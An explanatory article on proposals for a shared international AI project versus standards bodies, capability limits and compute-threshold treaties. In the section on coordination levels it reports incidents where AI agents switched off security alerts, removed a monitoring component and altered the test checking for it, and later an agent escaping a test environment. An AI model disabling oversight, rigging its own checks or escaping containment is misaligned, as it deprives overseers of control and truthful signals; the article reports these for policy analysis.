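# Can governments and firms build advanced AI together? The common project and the fragmentation of AI development

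## What a common AI project would be

A common AI project would be a single organisation that several states or firms own together and that develops the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for all of them. Nobody has yet built one whose models match the best commercial ones. Supporters usually have in mind something like CERN, the European physics laboratory in which dozens of countries take part. Sceptics reply that many rival companies in several countries already develop AI, each deciding for itself what to build and when. This is called fragmentation, and much of the dispute is about whether it rules out a common project or makes one more urgent.

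### Who builds advanced AI

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and most of these companies are American or Chinese. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Prominent Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. A frontier developer is an organisation whose best models are at or near the most capable in existence. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), writes of a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at that level, though the count depends on how close to the most capable models a developer's own must be.

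OpenAI's stated mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term may refer to much less capable AI in an official American text than in an AI laboratory's.

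The firms compete hard for customers, staff and capital. OpenAI had raised more than $122 billion in the year to April 2026, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. By then it had also dropped side projects such as its video generator to concentrate on coding tools for businesses, a market in which Anthropic was growing fast. Reuters, in *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), judged that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. Both are now preparing to go public, which would give many outside investors an interest in any decision to merge or to slow down.

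Much of the money goes on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which firms install by the thousand in data centres. Electricity limits how many chips a site can run, so companies often state their compute in gigawatts; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* describes an investor memo of April 2026 in which OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts, triple the previous year's, and Anthropic's at 1.4. OpenAI expected to reach about 30 gigawatts by 2030. These figures come from a company trying to attract investors, and the one for Anthropic is a rival's estimate. Even as rough orders of magnitude, they show why few organisations can train a frontier model from scratch, and why so many proposals for oversight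 begin with chips and power, which outsiders have some hope of counting.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many who could not train a model can run an open-weight one. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot later recall the copies. Lehane thinks most open models compete on cost, control and response speed rather than at the frontier, but he expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to today's best.

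Governments mostly act as funders, customers and regulators of the AI industry. They pay for research and computing centres, and they buy the products. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* recounts that OpenAI replaced Anthropic as a supplier to the US military in 2026, after Anthropic had insisted on restrictions on how the military could use its models. Regulation has so far been uneven. According to Inc. Russia, the US government relies on voluntary checks of new models before release, yet in June 2026 it imposed export restrictions on Anthropic because it feared vulnerabilities in the company's Fable model, and Anthropic closed access to the model for a time. A state can evidently intervene abruptly in one company's business without a general rule for the industry.

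### Four levels of coordination

People who call for "cooperation on AI" may want very different things. It helps to sort these proposals by how much each participant has to give up.

Exchanging information is the least demanding form of cooperation. *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), summarises a report that OpenAI published on 20 October 2026 about two incidents in which its own AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. In one, a model helping to repair an internal testing process had been instructed not to send chat messages. It applied the instruction to security alerts as well, and eventually switched them off. In the other, a model removed a monitoring component from a program and changed the test that checked for it. Rivals who read this can check their own systems for the same faults, and the disclosure has done OpenAI little harm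 beyond some embarrassment. For this to become an exchange, its competitors would have to publish their own incidents too.

In a project limited to shared standards, several developers accept the same rules for testing, security or reporting, but each continues to build its own models at its own speed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a body to set such rules, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), it is modeled on FINRA, the private regulator that supervises stockbrokers in the United States, and in October 2026 the three firms hoped to launch it around the turn of the year. They had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to outside evaluators. Meta and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed the plan, arguing that it would shield the largest laboratories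 from smaller competitors.

Agreeing on limits goes further, because a limit can stop a developer from doing something it is able to do and would profit from. Collective restraint means that several developers hold back from a step together, by agreement or under a common rule. The newest example is only a proposal. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI laboratories to agree on ceilings for how far AI may surpass people, and to pass each ceiling only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggest perplexity as the common yardstick. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. Altman and Brockman did not state where the first ceiling should lie, who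 would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that violated it. Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement can check that the others are keeping it, is a large subject of its own.

Pooling development is the level that counts as a common project proper. The participants put researchers, compute and models into one organisation and stop building frontier systems separately, at least for the work they have pooled. Here too, the example is a proposal. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and the company's then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, suggested that major governments could set up a project that many current efforts would join. It also offered an alternative, a collective agreement to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier, under which each company would continue to operate independently.

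Success at one level of cooperation is not evidence of success at the next, because each level requires firms to give up more. A company that publishes an incident report keeps its lead, its secrets and its investors. Adopting common tests takes time and money. A binding limit may make a company lose its place in the market, and a merger ends its independence. Firms may even find standards easy to share because standards leave the competition between them intact. If so, a successful standards body would be very little evidence that they are willing to merge. Reports often blur the difference between the two. Infobae, for example, presents the planned Standards Authority as a reduced version of a merger of the laboratories, although the firms would not pool models, compute or research under it.

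Conversely, a pooled project need not observe any limits. Its members could join forces to go faster than everyone outside it.

### Altman's three options

In mid-October 2026 Altman discussed several of these possibilities with OpenAI's staff. The talk became public through The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which relied on two unnamed people with knowledge of it. OpenAI has not published what he said as company strategy, and later press accounts repeat that report without adding independent witnesses. Altman described three ways the development of advanced AI might end up under control, and said OpenAI would have to decide within about a year which of them to promote.

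One was an international inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that monitors the civilian use of nuclear energy. Developers would remain separate and keep competing, but the agency would enforce safety standards. Altman had been advocating something similar since the 2023 post, which described an agency that could inspect systems, demand audits and track the use of compute and energy. Inc. Russia points out that such a body would depend on the cooperation of the states where frontier models originate. China is one of them. The talk apparently left open whether inspectors could enter a laboratory, see an unreleased model or halt a release. The answer would determine whether the agency amounted to shared standards with some policing or to real limits.

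Another was what Altman called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who floated the idea of a CERN for AI about ten years ago. The main laboratories would merge, or at least route their frontier research through one institution, which would supply new models to the participating countries. This is the fullest form of the common project. The label doesn't fit Hassabis's current position well, because in July 2026 he proposed a standards body rather than a merger.

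The remaining option involves no coordination. Altman called it the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. One developer is the first to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human work. The developer turns this into overwhelming economic power and then cuts every competitor off from compute. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes this last step as "melt everyone else's GPUs". Fragmentation would end because one firm had shut out the rest. Altman told staff that he thought this option was "terrible" and had included it for completeness. Some of them took it as a dig at Anthropic, given Yudkowsky's connections there. The name is again a loose fit. Yudkowsky did write in 2022 about burning all GPUs, but as an illustration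 of how drastic an act would have to be to stop others from building dangerous AI, and he added that he was not recommending it, as 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) notes.

Altman reportedly favoured the inspection agency, which is easy to believe because he has taken much the same position in public. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which he wrote with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that would help to coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow them down when necessary. According only to the unnamed sources, Altman also acknowledged that both the agency and the merger would need large-scale coordination among companies or governments, and that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its competitors in the meantime. Some weeks earlier, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company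 May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, he had told employees that the company might slow down and that he hoped others would too. The two statements are compatible only if competitors also slow down. Writers on AI policy use the term "race dynamics" when the fear that a rival will get ahead pushes a developer to cut safety or caution, and Altman's remark is an unusually plain account of that fear for a chief executive.

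### The argument from fragmentation

Behind the remark lies a general argument against the prospects of restraint. In its barest form it has three premises:

1. Many developers build advanced AI, and they act independently of one another.
2. Nothing binds them all.
3. Restraint fails if even a few developers stay out of it.

If all three hold, collective restraint will fail, and a common project seems even less likely because it requires more of its members than restraint does.

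The first premise is about how many actors there are and how independently they act. This is different from concentration, which is how much of a resource or capability a few actors hold. If five companies owned nearly all of the world's AI compute but made every decision without regard to one another, the field would be highly concentrated but uncoordinated.

The second premise has support from inside the industry. Lehane writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls the result a "fragmented system of private governance", though he is arguing for federal regulation. Infobae notes that the accord leading AI firms signed at the White House in September 2026 has no means of enforcement. California and New York have passed binding safety laws for frontier developers, but neither has authority over a laboratory in China that does no business in the state. The word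 "all" is therefore important in the premise, which describes a situation that governments could change.

The third premise is a prediction about behaviour. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted by Constantin). Altman and Brockman conclude from this that cautious laboratories need common rules to avoid losing ground. How much damage a few outsiders can do must depend on how far behind they are and what the others are refraining from.

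People who accept a good part of this argument draw conflicting conclusions from it. Some want a common project because merging the developers would remove the independence that the argument depends on. Others would keep the developers separate but hold them to common limits, checked by inspection. Some prefer several competing projects to a single one, and others want one country, in practice usually the United States, to get ahead and stay ahead.

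## The case for one shared international project

Supporters of a common project accept much of the argument from fragmentation, and in response they propose ending developers' independence, at least for the most advanced work.

### What one project could do

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, makes one of the fullest cases for a shared project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a post from late 2024. He imagines a small coalition of companies and countries that grows over time. It would first secure its chips and data centres against theft, then pool its work on safety, then push AI well past human intelligence, and finally distribute the results around the world.

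Brundage's main practical argument is that a single project far ahead of everyone else would have time to deal with safety problems. Several companies now have models of similar capability, so a company that stops to deal with such a problem may lose its place. The project would have what Brundage calls "breathing room". It could slow down when its tests went badly, and a small outside group could not catch up even by ignoring safety. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues more modestly that being able to pause "for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable". *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest version, a project that would stop building whenever it could not prove its models safe and start again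 only after new evidence or a breakthrough.

Brundage also argues that competition scatters expertise. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. In a joint project, staff from different firms would try to break one another's models before release. Outside scientists could study the inner workings of the strongest systems under controlled access, whereas today they mostly have to use weaker open-weight models. Chatham House, the London think tank, notes that a CERN-like body for studying the safety of frontier models would need privileged access to commercial laboratories' models. A body that trained the frontier models itself would already have that access. Hausenloy and colleagues admit, however, that many research groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety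 than one central institute. As a compromise, they would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though it would be somewhat less secure.

Another argument for a shared project is fairness. Brundage reasons that because everyone is exposed to the dangers of superhuman AI, everyone deserves a share of what it produces, and neither a company working for profit nor a government working for its own citizens should build it alone.

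Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds an argument based on cost. He expected a single frontier training run to cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and the computing cluster for it about ten times as much. Particle physicists pooled their money when accelerators outgrew national budgets, and the same might happen with AI. The argument looks weaker than it did in 2024, given how much OpenAI alone has raised since. Belfield accepted that the largest companies might manage hundreds of billions, and thought only a trillion-dollar cluster would probably need a state.

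The argument about time is the strongest of these, but the project would have to speed up before it could slow down. Forethought wants it to fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is decisively ahead, and accepts that AGI would then arrive earlier. Brundage also expects capabilities to advance faster once members combine their computing power. Both think that controlling the last stretch of development matters more than delaying its start. Someone who believes that safety research mainly needs more years could reasonably reject that trade-off. The lead would also have to last, and Brundage concedes that the competence of outsiders limits how long the project could wait.

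### From Marcus to Hassabis

The proposal began as a way to speed up AI research, not to end a race. In July 2017 Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had founded and sold an AI company, argued in the New York Times that AI was advancing too slowly because research was badly organised. *Gary Marx*, a blog post by apicciano that misspells his name in its title, reprints much of the article. Marcus wrote that university laboratories were too small. Teaching a machine to read, for instance, required advances in several fields, each a lifetime's work for one laboratory. Corporate laboratories, he argued, had the money but spent it on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He envied CERN's thousands of scientists and thought OpenAI, with about 50 staff, tiny by comparison. *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017), another blog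 post from that month, quotes his closing hope that an international mission would make AI "a public good, rather than the property of a privileged few".

apicciano raised the main objection as soon as the proposal was made, replying that Google, Apple and Facebook would never give up their own interest in the technology and would be wary of working together.

The European research network CLAIRE took up the phrase in 2018 to argue for publicly owned AI infrastructure, as its *CERN for AI* recounts. In October 2023, Marcus still supported the idea in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, but now as a "CERN for AI safety", and he wrote about deepfakes and elections rather than slow progress. The MAGIC proposal appeared in the same month. *Taking control* (2023) restates it and presents the consortium as the alternative to "a race between corporations".

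Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is now the best-known supporter of the idea. In February 2025, after the United States and Britain had declined to sign a statement on AI at a summit in Paris, he told Axios that rules for AI had to be international or nations would compete (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). He also said that cooperation seemed to be declining, and gave climate policy as an example. Two months later, DailyAI's *AGI by 2035* (2025) reported that he wanted both a CERN-style research hub and an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Altman later treated as alternatives.

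Hassabis made his most quoted statement at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He answered, "I think so," and then described a separate idea, which he said had always been his dream. As AGI came close, the best minds would collaborate in an international equivalent of CERN and take the final steps there with scientific rigour, helped by philosophers, economists and social scientists.

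Chang had asked about collective restraint, and Hassabis spent most of his answer on a common project. He also made his commitment to a pause conditional, saying that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West is "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. Wright remarked that this commitment was easy to make, because nobody expects every competitor to be willing to pause soon.

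By the summer of 2026, Hassabis was proposing something smaller. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and offers a standards body as the remedy. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*, the United States would lead the body and the laboratories would fund it. It would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Hassabis may still hope for a CERN for AI, but his views are no longer good evidence that one is practical.

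### Four designs

The label covers schemes with little in common beyond pooled resources. Besides MAGIC, three are detailed enough to compare. Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institution.

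| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | European CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Any state that signs the treaty | Nine founding states; other states and very large firms can buy in | The US, allied democracies and leading Western firms; not China | EU and EEA states, with the UK, Switzerland and Canada |
| **Votes** | No rules given | By share of ownership; the US has 52% | The US government decides after consulting allies | Member states keep final control through a board |
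| **Compute** | One secure facility, with state controls on chips and cloud providers | Half in the US, half in other founding states | A cluster in the US under US security | Pooled European capacity, partly for rent |
| **Outsiders** | May not train above a limit, suggested at 10²⁴ operations | Need approval to train above 10²⁷ operations, or lose access to AI trade | Face no ban, but the newest chips go to the project first | Carry on as competitors |
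| **Benefits** | Shared equitably among signatories | Profits by investment, with a reserved share for cooperative non-members | Access for participants, with the US gaining most | Directed at Europe's economy, security and research |

The operations in the table are the elementary calculations a computer performs while training a model (FLOP). Their total is a rough measure of the model's power, which outsiders can estimate from the chips used and the running time. MAGIC's suggested limit was strict even in 2023. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training the year before, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues would have governments require cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs, and would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out or cheated. They expect to lower the limit as developers learn to do more with less compute.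 All states could join the ban and share the benefits, while a much smaller group of vetted scientists did the sensitive research. The paper sets aside political feasibility and gives no voting rules, so it offers little explanation of how countries would establish this arrangement.

Belfield's partnership would grow in stages. The members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, train one model as a pilot and, if that went well, invest in a larger cluster. Private and national projects would merge into it only later. Belfield bases the plan on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies contribute money and parts and the United States remains in charge. Manufacturers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively for a time, and then to licensed users in member states once the partnership had moved to newer ones. The plan would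 not forbid anyone to train a frontier model, and companies outside the partnership could still build smaller models or build on the partnership's.

He also ranks three kinds of project (private, national and allied) on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he doesn't weight the qualities. A reader who cares mainly about feasibility would put the allied project last.

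The European design has a different purpose. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that Europe will miss the AI boom as it missed the internet boom, and they ask for €30–35 billion over three years to build trustworthy general-purpose AI. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund research, and two expert boards would advise on the mission and on when to scale up or deploy a system. They favour setting up the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership that EU law already provides for. If it succeeded, it would add another frontier developer without merging any of the existing ones.

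### The Forethought treaty, step by step

Forethought's draft is the most useful of the four to examine closely because it gives percentages. It is a plain-English text at the end of a research note, and the author expects many of its specifics to be wrong. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the notes as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and says Forethought does not plan to continue this line of research. The draft's core idea is that an international project would bring most of its benefits if states other than the US had a real say over just a few decisions.

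The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Other countries, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, could join later by buying a stake. China and Taiwan would both be invited on these terms. Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips, but the note leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. A country that stays outside could still be "in good standing" if it has trained nothing above the limit without permission and has not attacked members. It would then receive part of the profits, paid access to models and a promise that the project will not use AI against its sovereignty. Members would shut all other countries out of trade in AI.

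Votes are proportional to ownership. The United States has 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% is for sale to later members, though companies cannot vote their shares. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, so the US can decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. These include choosing the company that does the work, setting limits on the values it trains into the AI, releasing a model, admitting or excluding countries, and changing the treaty. Since everyone else together has only 48%, the US can veto any major decision.

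It is less clear whether other members could block a major decision that the United States wants. If all shares count towards the total, the US is almost 15 points short of the two-thirds it needs, and the other founders' 15% would be just enough to make up the difference. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the US would hold 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%, and could pass the decision alone. Forethought's commentary on the plan adds a condition that two-thirds of the founding states must also agree to major decisions, which would let any four of the nine block one. The draft treaty omits this condition, so the allies' say over the most important decisions could depend on how many shares companies buy.

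The commentary adds physical safeguards against an American takeover. The leaders of all founding states would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt its finished models and give each founder a piece, so that nobody could run a model unless two-thirds of the founders consented. Forethought proposes this only if it is technically feasible. These safeguards may protect the smaller members better than their votes do, since half of the computing power would be in the United States.

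**What the project may train.** The treaty sets no limit on the capabilities of the AI the project may train. The project is to build AGI, defined as AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people, and then superintelligence, under a safety policy that needs a two-thirds vote. Other developers in member countries may train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval, and must let inspectors verify that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. MAGIC, by comparison, would ban such training outright above a threshold a thousand times lower. The treaty's rule is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement without restricting useful AI. The arrangement is provisional, and a permanent one is to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

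The project would hire one or more existing firms to do the development (Forethought mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). The project would own the models, although its members could vote to give a company commercial rights. A firm that didn't win the contract could buy non-voting shares, train models below the limit, or apply for permission to exceed it. For a company whose value depends on having the best model, being left with these options would be close to leaving the business.

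### Why a leader would join

A country or company that is ahead gives up the most by pooling its work, so any design has to explain what it gets in return. Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would get shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Forethought adds that other countries could threaten to withhold the machines needed to make advanced chips, sell to China instead, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project. It admits that many of these threats are far from what governments would do today. They become plausible if leaders believe that AI is about to start improving itself rapidly, because a country left out would then fear losing all power over its future. Forethought thinks American leaders are less likely to come to believe this than to treat AI as another electricity or internet, so its project is most likely to happen in the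 scenario it considers less probable.

Belfield makes a similar case based on the supply chain. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies dominate the stages between the design of an American AI chip and its installation in an American data centre, and allies could in theory put those resources into a project without the United States. He doubts that this threat is credible, since the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China. The allies could still offer money, talent and energy in exchange for consultation, which may well suit Washington. This also shows the tension between feasibility and shared control, since both plans appeal to the leading country by letting it keep most of the control. MAGIC would bind the leading country as tightly as any other, and it offers the least explanation of why that country would agree.

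Companies are a separate problem. When a student asked Brundage why the idea was controversial, he pointed to the interests it would hurt. He later decided that this answer was wrong and that the biggest obstacle was "the lack of a detailed plan that addresses natural concerns about feasibility", above all a plan that fits the incentives of companies and nations. On a forum for effective altruists, a commenter replying to *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, a post promoting MAGIC, argued that any design would still lack the agreement of the main countries and companies.

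Brundage suggests that firms might take part because they prefer a joint project to nationalisation or harsh regulation, and that chipmakers could also sell to it. Firms could begin small, with one company committing 1% of its compute, a rival matching it, and the first then going to 3%, so that no one takes a large risk at any step. Their promises could also become binding only when enough others have signed. Brundage leaves open how members would earn money from what they built together, which their investors are likely to ask first, and he suspects that they would need special permission under competition law. Belfield argues that buying the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars, that seizing them would lead to lawsuits, and that they will cooperate willingly only if they can profit from frontier AI.

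Brundage wrote before Forethought and the Centre for Future Generations published their blueprints, so the complaint about missing detail is now weaker for states. It still applies to companies, because Forethought's treaty specifies each country's deal to the percentage point but has no terms under which two rival laboratories would hand over their best unreleased models.

### An allied project without China

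Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses and the risk of espionage would be too great. Forethought would welcome China as a later member but assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founding one. When Forethought compares its plan with one led by the United Nations, it lists China's likely absence as a disadvantage of its own plan that could lead to "racing or conflict". In either version, a project that ended competition among Western laboratories would still face at least one powerful rival.

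Supporters give two reasons to think that the remaining race would be milder. First, a project with nearly all the best chips and many of the best researchers would have such a large lead that it could be careful without much fear of a competitor. Second, Belfield argues that Beijing would have less to fear from a joint project than from a purely American one, because an American leader could hardly plan a surprise attack with AI if several allied governments and companies had to go along with it. The partnership would also have to produce safety assessments for its own members, and it could show edited versions to China and might in time admit inspectors.

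Chinese leaders may see it differently. Belfield's plan depends on keeping the newest chips from them, and Forethought's would cut off trade in AI with any country that trained large models without permission. Belfield acknowledges that rivals could feel threatened. He thinks a state that cannot win a race can submit, negotiate or turn to coercion, including cyberattacks and threats of military strikes. Consolidating the Western laboratories would bring China closer to that choice, and its decision would depend partly on the terms offered. Forethought's plan offers better terms, since a country that stops training frontier models gets money, access and guarantees without having to join.

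The project's lead is uncertain because it rests mostly on compute, and Belfield says his scenarios would be much less compelling if better algorithms made scale less important. Only months later, Petropoulos and colleagues took the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek on comparatively modest resources as a sign that the richest player would not automatically win. They meant this to encourage Europe, but it also weakens the case for a project that relies on being too far ahead to catch. Brundage thinks China could make enough of its own chips within several years to compete more directly. He would rather bring China in early, and sees a serious chance of doing so if the project starts with security and is open about what it is doing.

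An allied project could end the race among its members and still leave a race between two blocs. If it led by several years, it could pause and bargain, but if it led by only a few months, it would be under much the same pressure as the separate companies are now, with a hostile state as its main competitor. Hassabis said at Davos that a pause by the West alone would be no use, which counts against any version of the project that puts off seeking China's agreement.

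## The case for shared limits instead of a shared project

States could agree to ban certain AI systems without developing AI together. People who favour this approach fear a race as much as supporters of a joint project do, but they doubt that a joint laboratory would end it.

### Limits before laboratories

A joint laboratory restrains only the developers who join it. Others can continue until a separate limit stops them. MAGIC and Forethought's treaty both include such a limit, whereas Belfield's partnership depends on staying ahead. If a project's lead is uncertain, governments would therefore have to negotiate limits whether or not they also pooled their researchers.

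Supporters of limits add that the joint laboratories governments are most likely to fund would do the least for safety. A new public laboratory would probably be at least one model generation behind the leading firms. Merging those firms would matter far more, but their owners would have to give up control, and governments would find it much easier to set up an agency alongside them. If a catastrophe could be only a few years away, these supporters argue, diplomats should spend the time on rules. This reasoning assumes that a lack of enforcement is a bigger problem than a lack of research. Anyone who thinks nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe has a reason to want a shared research institute as well, though it need not train frontier models.

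Another argument, from history, is that political agreement comes first and technical bodies grow out of it. The European Union agreed on its AI Act before settling many of the details, which its AI Office has been working on since. Governments signed the Vienna Convention on ozone in 1985 and added binding controls in the Montreal Protocol two years later. But these precedents don't quite show that limits come first. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the Vienna Convention committed its members to research and put no binding restrictions on emissions. The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it much of its present work. A political commitment did come early in each case, but a joint laboratory could also start from one.

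The proposed body to police the limits usually resembles the IAEA, the model that Altman told his staff he preferred. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and facilities, and the agency checks that nobody diverts them to weapons. In return, these countries may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, count more than 700 declared facilities that the agency monitors. They would apply the same bargain to AI chips, which a country could own and run as long as inspectors could check what the chips were doing. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, one co-author concedes two differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments own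 the nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI, and more powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous.

### Miotti's case for a ban

Andrea Miotti co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, which combined a worldwide ban with a single exempt laboratory. He now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for the ban alone. He made the case for it in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* in September 2026, shortly after an Anthropic engineer resigned, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By then, several AI companies' chief executives were calling for slower development, but Miotti thinks slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction. The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, disagrees. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, arguing that people can slow its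 arrival but not prevent it.

Miotti wants countries to ban superintelligence at home and then make bilateral agreements. They would deter everyone else by using Western countries' control over advanced chips. He rejects a global regulator and would let other AI development continue, including for defence. Legislators have taken up parts of this. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has announced legislation that would direct the government to work with other countries towards the same end, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

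Rival states might agree to this because none of them has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, the London defence think tank. But they share that interest only if they all expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable, because a government that thought it could control it would see it as a decisive advantage over its rivals.

Miotti's plan also doesn't say how anyone would recognise a violation. He describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. An inspector can't apply this description to a model that a company has yet to train. Governments that control the supply of chips can see who has them, but not what the owners are running on them. A treaty would need a quantity that both sides can measure before training starts.

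### A draft for Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, base their limits on the amount of computation. Their draft, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence until the world can develop it safely, which they think may take decades.

The United States and China would lead. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but let everyone else continue, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would therefore have to bring in the rest of the world by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where that failed.

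An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus, initially with these two countries as its only members. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the rules, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of this body could tighten a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. So neither country could loosen the rules, or tighten them for long, without the other's consent. Other countries could join the agreement and make suggestions, but would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members.

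The core of the draft is a set of thresholds for training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model. This is the limit that MAGIC suggested.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.
- For models that already exist, the ceiling on further training is 10²³.

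The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. The main ceiling is below the computation that the better models of 2025 needed; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The ceiling is deliberately low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Under the rule for the middle band, a Chinese official could stop an American company from training a model far smaller than those it already sells.

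Each country would also have to restrict research into better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors from the two powers could interview scientists, and auditors could work inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would have a right to protection from retaliation, and member states would offer them asylum.

If one country suspected another of hiding something, it could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so as the draft is worded, the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep their own intelligence operations and requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with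 both. If a country refused an inspection, that would presumably also be some evidence that it was hiding something, though not proof.

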